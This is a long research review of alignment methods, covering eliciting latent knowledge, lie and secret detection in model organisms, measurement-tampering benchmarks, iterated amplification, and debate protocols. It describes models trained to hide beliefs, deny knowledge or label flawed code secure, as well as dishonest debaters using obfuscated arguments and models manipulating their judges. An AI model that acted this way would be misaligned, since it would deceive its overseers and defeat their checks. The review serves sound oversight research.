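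Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave true answers on Bob's when placed in the middle layers of the network. Probes in later layers sometimes switched to predicting the model's output. Giving true answers and predicting the output both fit the training data, as in ARC's game, and the researchers needed a rule of thumb for choosing the layer.

The experiment would not detect a human simulator modelled on Alice. She is never wrong, even on hard questions, so a probe that reports what she would answer gets a perfect score.

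*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a closer match to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that holds a "Diamond" object. One piece of code is meant to protect the diamond, another is meant to steal it, and three checks then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. A program might remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two checks so that they always report a diamond. The researchers can tell for certain whether the diamond is safe by checking whether the object is still in the list.

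The detector gets reliable labels only for programs made of simple actions, which never fool the checks. It must then tell real diamonds from fakes when all three checks are positive. Here the counterpart of the human simulator is a detector that predicts whether all three checks will be positive. It fits every reliable label but fails on the fakes, so this benchmark does catch it.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but it is unclear how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels, because the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent. On the most realistic dataset, where a detector must decide whether code that passes its tests is actually correct, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and such a probe.

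One of the better techniques learns from programs where the checks disagree, which happens when an attempt at tampering fails. In the breaker's scenario, the thief steals the diamond only if nobody can notice, so there would be no such examples to learn from.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In 2025 researchers began hiding specific facts in models, and simple questioning did well at uncovering them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a word without ever using it. Both questioning and tools that analyze the model's activations found the word.

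Their harder follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added a model that obeys an encoded instruction without revealing it, and another that gives advice assuming the user is a woman (or a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without help from each method. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check every guess.

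The most effective method was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model complete it. With this method, or by having the model write the user's next line, the auditor identified the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. It mostly failed to identify the taboo word, which training had strongly suppressed, though asking for the word in another language helped.

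Tools that read activations also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. The researchers think this is because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations at that moment. ARC's predictor, by contrast, has to work out what happened to the diamond to predict the video. In an earlier draft, the activation tools looked much stronger on the taboo model because the training data contained too little unrelated conversation, which biased the model's activations towards its secret.

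*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested the taboo and gender models again, using only their activations. A system trained to describe activations did best on the secret words, and a method that needed no training came close. The second method did better on gender.

A reporter that outputs what a person would conclude from the model's denials would fail the gender test, so passing it requires more than human simulation. But the secrets are facts that anyone could state, and a single round of training put them in the model. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find.

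### Detecting lies

A lie detector has an easier task than a reporter because it only has to flag replies that contradict what the model believes, without supplying the truth. Deciding which replies are lies is still hard. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers seven kinds of situation and four models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the benchmark counts a reply as an instructed lie if somebody told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. In other settings, the model pretends not to know something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of the settings.

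*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of deception needed to test a detector properly. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in either case it is not lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to conceal things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One model assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it needs the feminine forms, but it denies knowing the user's gender when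 asked directly.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is guessing. The medians for three detectors were:

| Detector | What it uses | Lies requested in the prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
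| Unrelated questions | how the model answers 50 unrelated yes-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The third detector comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). A fourth uses another language model to read the written reasoning and judge whether the reply is a lie. It scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only the examples in which the reasoning showed the belief, which favours this detector. They also found a calibration mistake in the original Apollo work, which had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

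All four detectors did better on requested lies when the models were more capable, across 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. This is the best evidence that stronger models might be easier to read, but it doesn't cover lies that training instils. A human simulator would also do well on these lies because they are about trivia, so a detector that flags whatever an informed person would call false gets almost all of them right. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might contribute to a wider audit but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

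*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming in its title that probes "Effectively Detect Sabotage and Catch Unverbalized Deception". Some of its test data comes from Liars' Bench models trained to answer wrongly when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name. Those answers could be automatic responses to the trigger, so detecting them would be weaker evidence that probes can catch a model hiding a belief.

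### Knowledge that researchers did not plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses models that Chinese developers trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, rather than planting a secret in a model. The Qwen3 models often make false statements about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions about them, picked those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and used 90 of these as the test. They took the true facts from an uncensored model and had another model check them.

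When asked to classify its own replies as true or false, a censored model came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. Probes did about as well with less computation. One of the best methods for getting true answers in the first place was to drop the usual conversation format and have the model continue a document in which a censored AI answers and then an "Unbiased AI" does. No method removed all the false answers.

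The model simulates the "Unbiased AI" as a character. This works for Tiananmen because many people have written accurately about it, so the character can draw on everything the model knows on the subject. If only the model knew the answer, the character might give the answer a well-informed person would believe, as a human simulator would.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came closer to a model that knows more than its overseer. They collected 500 pieces of code with known security flaws, using labels from public databases that other models had checked. A small model, acting as the overseer, found 91% of the easy flaws in the test set but only 8% of the hard ones. A larger model found 98% and 71%. The team trained the larger model to report the flaws that the overseer could find and to call the rest of the code secure,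 even though its private reasoning still identified the flaws there. Its replies are therefore roughly what a human simulator would output.

Earlier models with hidden abilities revealed them after some prompting or light retraining. Finke and colleagues argue that a method's success on these models reflects their weakness more than the method's strength, so it is poor evidence of how the method would work on more capable ones. Their own strongest model resists ten rounds of prompting by the overseer. It also resists further training on answers written in pirate English, which had worked on earlier models, but it only partly resists retraining in general. The elicitation methods they list include prompting, retraining and adding noise to the weights, but no probe or other tool that reads activations. Nobody has yet compared questioning the model with reading its activations on the test that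 most resembles ARC's problem.

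## Iterated amplification: building an aligned system from any learner

In the code-security experiment, the larger model could call flawed code secure because its overseer couldn't find the flaws. One remedy is to help the overseer with copies of the model it oversees. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of the current model. Developers train the next model on those answers and repeat the process. Christiano began working on this scheme in 2016, years before the builder-breaker game. He designed it as a reduction, so that it would work with any learning algorithm that meets a few conditions.

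### Reductions in learning theory

Boosting is the classic example of a reduction. Suppose a learning algorithm takes examples with yes-or-no labels, each with a weight for how much it counts, and returns a rule that does only a little better than guessing. Boosting runs the algorithm, raises the weights of the examples the rule got wrong, and runs it again. After many rounds it takes a weighted vote among all the rules. If every rule has an error of at most ½ − γ, the vote's error on the training examples after *T* rounds is at most e^(−2γ²*T*). For rules that are right 60% of the time, γ is 0.1, and 231 rounds bring the error below 1%. After 346 rounds it is below one in 1,000, so the vote makes no mistakes on a training set of 1,000 examples.

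This calculation doesn't depend on how the algorithm finds its rules. But the vote can go wrong unless the algorithm beats guessing for every set of weights that boosting gives it, including weights that fall almost entirely on the hardest examples.

Christiano wanted the same arrangement for alignment. The black box is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a system by trial and error to earn high scores, called rewards. In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) set the goal of producing "aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work". His sample code, part of a project called ALBA, imports the algorithm from a package named "capabilities". The rest of the program only has to supply good rewards, so developers can swap in a better algorithm without changing anything else.

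### The scheme step by step

Christiano's 2017 version goes as follows:

1. Start with a person, *H*, whom the developers trust.
2. Turn *H*'s judgements into rewards and train a model, *A*, on them. *A* is faster than *H* but less capable. This step is often called distillation.
3. Give *H* an hour for each question and let *H* consult *A* thousands of times. The combination, *Hᴬ*, is far slower than *A* but should make better decisions. This step is amplification.
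4. Train a new model, *A*⁺, with *Hᴬ* as the judge.
5. Repeat with *A*⁺ as the assistant.

The safety argument is inductive. If the judge is well-intentioned and training preserves this, the new model is well-intentioned. If a trusted person relies on well-intentioned assistants, the combined system should also be well-intentioned, and it becomes the next judge. Christiano had not formalised either claim and was unsure whether anyone could.

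The induction depends on three assumptions:

- Reward learning works, meaning that developers can turn the judge's opinions into rewards that a learner can train on.
- Training is robust, so the model stays well-intentioned on inputs unlike those it trained on. Christiano considered this the largest technical uncertainty.
- Hard tasks can be decomposed, meaning that a person who splits a task among copies of a model does better than one copy alone.

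For every level of ability below the learning algorithm's limit, amplification must also be able to lift some model past that level. If it fails at some level, the models stop improving there, while an unaligned model trained with the same algorithm goes further.

The scheme also has to be competitive. In Christiano's example of an acceptable cost, reward learning and robustness add 10% to the cost of training. Consulting *Hᴬ* costs 1,000 times as much as running *A*, but training does so only once per 10,000 runs of *A*, which adds another 10%. If each model takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier models together add 25% to the last one's training time.

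A more efficient version trains a single model that also assists its own judge. The model could learn to manipulate the judge, who would then reward manipulation. To prevent this, *H* can sometimes work without the model or with an older copy of it.

Because the scheme treats the learner as a black box, it would also work with evolutionary search, which many people had considered especially hard to control. But it doesn't cover systems that plan by searching through possible futures, such as the camera machine. Christiano thought the strategy might have as much as a 50% chance of eventually producing well-intentioned, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems.

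### A test on toy problems

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a simpler version in which the model, *X*, learns by imitation instead of rewards. In one task, a rule moves each of 64 items to a position, and the question is where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. *H* asks *X* where the item is after 20 applications, and then where an item in that position will be after 20 more. *H* can look up a single application directly.

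At first *X* answers at random, but *H* can answer the easiest questions without help, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns those answers too. A second network learns to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines the answers, so that *H* doesn't have to do this every time.

On all five toy tasks, *X* learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training *X* required consulting *H* between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

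This is good evidence that the loop can reach correct answers without an answer key. But *H* was a hand-written program that always split questions correctly, so the result gives no evidence that people can split up real ones. The paper argues that real tasks should work too, since the copies only have to help a little. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one still give *X* something to learn from. The paper's example is a choice between two designs for a transit system, where copies of the model could estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks, and a person would weigh the results.

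### How errors compound, and when voting repairs them

Christiano and colleagues found that *X* was always less accurate than the system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level of difficulty than *X* was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from *X* to answer each question correctly.

To see how fast such losses grow, suppose questions split into three sub-questions at each of six levels. Answering the top question then takes 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 729 = 1,093 steps. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, and a single wrong step spoils the final answer, the chance of a spoiled answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹³, or about 66%.

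Voting can repair this. If three copies perform each step and the majority answer goes up to the next level, a step fails only when at least two copies are wrong. If each copy has error rate ε, the probability of this is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about three in a million here.

| Levels | Steps | Spoiled answers, one copy per step | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 3.9% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
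| 6 | 1,093 | 66% | 0.33% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 88,573 | nearly 100% | 23% | 0.09% |

The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of levels, but the failure rate of a vote falls exponentially with the number of voters. The number of voters therefore only has to grow in proportion to the number of levels, which adds little computation.

The table assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies of one model usually don't. If a question misleads the model 90% of the time, a majority vote of three copies gets it wrong 97% of the time. Like boosting, the procedure needs a learner that beats guessing on whatever questions it is given, however unusual they are.

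Voting also requires the correct copies to recognise each other's answers as good. Christiano, who called this kind of repair reliability amplification, gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that pick different good answers can't agree, voting can't filter out the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1%. His procedure therefore has three copies discuss the question before they propose answers and vote. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could still sway the discussion.

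Voting seems to work well where the answers can be checked. According to a personal research note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system called MAKER used votes among language-model samples to complete a million steps without an error. But MAKER had a deterministic check for its steps, which a person judging transit designs lacks.

### When no single decision matters much

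In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the scheme on the blog of his institute, MIRI. He could not see any concrete version in which all the parts worked at once. Among other things, he worried that a learned model would match its training data but go wrong on special inputs that look ordinary to people. Christiano answered that developers can retrain the model if the inputs change, and that gradient descent seemed to adapt with low regret in every experiment he knew of.

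That answer assumes that people can tolerate the mistakes made before retraining. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defined a separate problem in which this assumption holds. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let *T* be the number of decisions and *k* the number the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data. Let ρ be the largest difference any one decision can make, assuming the AI behaves well from then on. The goal is for the total outcome to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*.

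The argument compares two histories, one in which the AI makes every decision well and the one that actually happens. Replacing the good decisions with the actual ones, one at a time from the beginning, turns the first history into the second in *T* steps, and each step makes the outcome worse by at most ρ. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of the shortfalls on single decisions, and developers can train the model to make each of these small. If the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point), then by a standard theorem gradient descent keeps the sum within the bound.

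Suppose an AI approves purchases, a bad approval costs at most $100, and developers retrain after every ten decisions. With a constant of 1, the bound is $100 × 10 × √*T*:

| Decisions | Bound on total loss | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| 100,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $0.10 |

The average loss shrinks towards zero even though nobody anticipated the difficult purchases. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the AI would have to make 10²⁰ decisions before the bound on the average loss fell to $1, and the bound doesn't rule out a billion-dollar mistake on the first day. If that mistake also gives the AI control over its own retraining, the argument fails, because later data no longer corrects the AI's behavior. A later section covers separate theoretical work on regret with irreversible mistakes.

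Low-stakes alignment makes an assumption about the AI's environment but none about its internals. Any learner with a low-regret guarantee can replace gradient descent. The theorem requires convex losses, though, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. For these, Christiano gives only a heuristic argument that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, it handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike. He also notes that any satisfactory alignment method must already show that the aligned model is not much harder to find.

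Developers also need rewards that reflect how good a decision was, which may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Without such rewards, a world with many safeguards could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. One reader wrote in a later review that existing techniques had nearly solved the low-stakes problem, but described no test involving decisions that people could not judge.

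### Inaccessible information

By 2020 Christiano had objected that his own scheme might not get a model to report everything it represents. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also get that information right. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak, but they can't check a claim about what she is thinking. A model may need to represent her thoughts to predict her words, yet never report them.

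*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the gap by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network on the positions of the planets and get accurate predictions many days ahead. Someone with a thousand copies of this network could predict where Mars will be on a thousand different nights but still couldn't explain why it moves.

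Amplification helps with this only if the copies can retrace how the model acquired its knowledge. In the failure story about AI assistants in *My research methodology*, they can't, because the search that produced the model's predictions is too long to repeat. People who refuse to use those predictions have an uncompetitive AI, while people who use them can't tell whether a plan tampers with something off camera.

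Christiano compared the disadvantage of refusing to that of a company that decides everything by quick experiments on what it can measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill. An AI with an easily measured goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't have this disadvantage. For people to fare well, one particular quantity has to be accessible, which is how well things are going for them, whereas a dangerous AI can pursue any accessible goal.

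He concluded that neither amplification nor debate, in which models argue in front of a judge, was likely to be a complete solution. He next proposed imitative generalisation, and ELK came after that. The 2020 objection already included a model that gives whatever answer will best satisfy its trainers, an early form of the human simulator. The objection also explains why ELK requires a reporter with access to the predictor's internal calculations. A reduction uses only a learner's answers, so it can work with any learner, but it has no other access to the learner's knowledge.

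### Guarantees from several imperfect models

More recent black-box theory starts with several models from different sources and asks what a user can safely get from them together. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that none of the models has the user's goals. Model *i* gives a score *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) to the user taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and the user's own score is *u*(*a*, *y*). The condition is that some mixture of the models' scores comes close to the user's:

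|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every *a* and *y*

The weights *wᵢ* can't be negative and add up to at most 1, and *c* is a constant. Their example is a doctor who consults AI models funded by drug companies. To put numbers on it, suppose each model adds 0.2 to the patient's benefit when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and subtracts 0.2 when she prescribes the rival's:

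| Prescription | Patient's benefit | Company A's model | Company B's model | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's drug | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B's drug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Neither model shares the doctor's goals, but the average of their goals matches hers exactly. Suppose both models withhold the evidence and the doctor prescribes A's drug. Company B could raise its score from 0.3 to 0.8 by releasing a model that shows her the evidence. This means the situation is not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no company gains by changing its model alone. In general, if the user gets less than the best available outcome, the mixture also scores below its best, so at least one company would gain by leading the user to that outcome.

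Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided such a model could have led her to the best action. In another version, the user tests all the models, uses only the best one, and gets nearly the same result without that condition. The theorems concern scores and conversations, not the models' architecture.

The theorems require the models' biases to cancel. Suppose rest would help the patient most, with a value of 0.65, but both companies gain an extra 0.1 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. The average then gives B's drug 0.7, and no other weighting puts rest ahead of both drugs. Companies that train on similar data and similar human ratings could easily share a bias like this, such as a tendency to say what people find convincing, as the human simulator does. The theorems also assume that the user knows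 how each model will behave in conversation and that companies choose their models without colluding.

To test the condition, the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its verdicts as the user's. They then rephrased its prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect copies. The best mixture of copies matched the original much better than any single copy did, but the copies' verdicts probably scatter around the original's, which makes the condition easy to meet. A comparison with real people's answers to opinion polls is more persuasive, and mixtures of language models again came closer to individual people than any one model did.

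*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on a related method, replaces the condition on mixtures with an honest majority, a condition from cryptography under which an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. The combined system can decline to answer, and its guarantees depend only on how much the good models overlap in the answers they are likely to give. The speaker could not say where the good models would come from.

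## Debate as an interactive proof

The schemes in the previous section need a trustworthy first overseer, biases that cancel, or an honest majority of models. Debate instead has two equally able models argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards them only for winning the judge's verdict. The theory of debate comes from interactive proofs, the part of computer science that studies how to check the claims of someone more powerful who may be lying.

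### Checking a claim without working it out

Ann is colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls which look the same to her are red and green. She hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. Her friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and if she repeats the test 20 times, his chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. Ann can therefore check the claim without seeing the difference or trusting her friend.

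In an interactive proof, Ann is the verifier and her friend is the prover. The verifier may use only polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The prover has unlimited computing power. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such a verifier can check the answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

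Shamir's theorem applies only to mathematically exact questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the methods behind it require the actual code that checks an answer. When a model drafts a contract, a person judges the result, and nobody has code for that judgment. Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and the theorem is false for computations that consult an oracle. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

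### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. For example, asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. If both sides always pick their best reply, this one line of argument has the same winner as a search through every possible argument.

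The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To see how far this could extend a judge's reach, the paper replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no:

| Statements | Alice wins if | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| none | *H*(*q*) | those it can answer alone (P) |
| Alice makes one | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | those whose solutions it can check (NP) |
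| Alice, then Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | one level above NP |
| alternating, for polynomially many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | all of PSPACE |

The last row is the theorem that any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play means that each debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists, even if that requires searching exponentially many possible debates. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". But the game doesn't restrict how the debaters work internally, so the claim about optimal play covers any model that achieves it.

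### Halving a million steps

Suppose a program adds 1,048,576 payments to an account, and Alice claims the final balance is $5,000,000. Bob also ran the program and got $100 less. The judge can add one payment to a balance but doesn't have time to add a million.

Alice states the balance after payment 524,288. If her figure is wrong, Bob chooses the first half. If it is right, he chooses the second half, which starts from a balance they agree on and ends at one they dispute. Alice then states the balance in the middle of the chosen half, and they repeat the process.

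| Rounds completed | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After twenty rounds they agree that the balance before one payment was $3,112,400 and that the payment was $250. Alice claims that the balance afterwards was $3,112,750. The judge adds the payment to the earlier balance, gets $3,112,650 and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth throughout, the last sum would have matched her claim whichever halves Bob chose.

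A program with 2³⁰⁰ steps would need only 300 rounds, so in theory debate can handle computations that long. But Bob needs to know the true balance halfway through the program, and no computer could run it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests in which people acted as both debaters and judges, with physics among the subjects. Dishonest debaters found loopholes, and the researchers changed the rules to close them. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. This stops the opponent from changing the meaning of an ambiguous word halfway through. The researchers found no rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments.

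Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long, has any prime factors. Quick tests show that it does, but there is no known efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but working out which one would be a step towards factoring the number. Halving fails here because Bob no longer has the correct intermediate answers.

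Even if a judge learned to distrust this particular argument, Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious ones for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater supports an answer with sub-claims that are each probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims of this kind are all true is one in 1,024. At least one is almost certainly false, but even the debater who made the argument doesn't know which.

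The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest arguments can be long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain a mistake somewhere. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, the judge has to check 500 steps at random for an even chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. In complexity terms, people can trust debaters limited to polynomial time only on questions in MA, roughly those with a written proof that a fast checker using random numbers can verify. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be right because of long experience that doesn't reduce to steps a layperson can follow, which is also why debate doesn't solve ELK.

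### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate uses arguments that are short enough to search. Suppose a computation takes *T* steps, some of which put a question of length *l* to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate with cross-examination can settle its result at these costs, up to constant factors:

- an honest debater does *T* log *T* work;
- the judge does *l* log *T* work;
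- people answer a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is.

The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob picks one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *T* = 1 million steps, log *T* is about 20, so each debater does roughly *T* log *T* = 20 million operations. In this protocol, Alice can't hide a flaw in an argument about the factors of RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

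Real people give different answers to the same question, so in another version Alice states how likely a person is to say yes. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and gives a probability of ¾ that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find one.

This version assumes that the computation is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K*δ. The number of human answers then grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on *T*. It can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million answers even if *K* is 1. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the theorem is about how the required resources grow.

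Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when its own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to focus on part of the argument again, which is how the obfuscation problem arose.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

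Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let debaters zoom in without asking either of them to locate a mistake. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice breaks her claim into *q* sub-claims that together settle it.
2. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
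4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim for *d* rounds, and human judgement settles the last one.

Each round's payoff is the difference between Bob's estimate for the current claim and the value his new estimates imply for it. Alice gains this amount if she correctly named the direction of his error and loses it if she was wrong. The stakes grow every round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses.

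Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that exactly one claim is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't tell either, whichever range she picks will be free of factors 90% of the time, as Bob estimated, so on average she gains nothing by challenging him.

The theorem bounds Alice's payoff from below and above. If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is stable, a condition explained below, she can earn an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. For every Alice, there is also a Bob that holds her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. So if nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can give,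 an Alice trained to near-optimal play answers almost every question correctly.

Bob's strategy needs up to about *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η² calls to Alice's strategy, where *n* is the length of the question. The first two factors multiply to 128 for two sub-claims, 163,840 for five and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice has to break each claim into only a few parts. The error η must also be much smaller than the payoff. With ρ = 4, five rounds and η at 1% of the payoff, 1/η² is about 170 billion. The paper calls Bob's effort comparable to Alice's, which is true in the sense that the number of calls doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are, but making that many calls is far from practical.

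The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him with a form of gradient descent that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win some of them with a wrong answer.

### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are coordinated.

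Say 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Somebody would have to overturn 100 of the 400 to defeat it, so even if the errors fall in the worst way, each supporting study must be wrong with probability ¼. This gives ρ = 4. The same calculation for other arguments gives:

| Argument | Supporting parts | Parts that must fail | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
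| 400 of 600 studies agree | 400 | 100 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 330 of 600 studies agree | 330 | 30 | 11 | 161,051 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| a proof with 100 steps | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

The paper argues that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on many imprecise judgements all being right. This is reasonable for drug trials, but mathematical proofs do depend on every step being right, and for those the paper suggests proof-checking software. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, since Bob doesn't need stability to defeat false arguments.

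The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities where the proof needed the separate probability of each sub-claim. This mistake invalidated the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Theorems of 2026

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which sub-claims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random to continue with. A standard optimisation method computes the best probability of picking each sub-claim. In the drug example, Bob picks each of the 400 supporting studies with equal probability. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 100 of her 400 claims about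 them are false, so he picks a false one at least a quarter of the time.

Over *d* levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. The last column of the table therefore gives the average number of debates Bob may need to catch one lie over five levels. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Alice must still be able to answer all her sub-claims, but Bob doesn't have to know which one is false.

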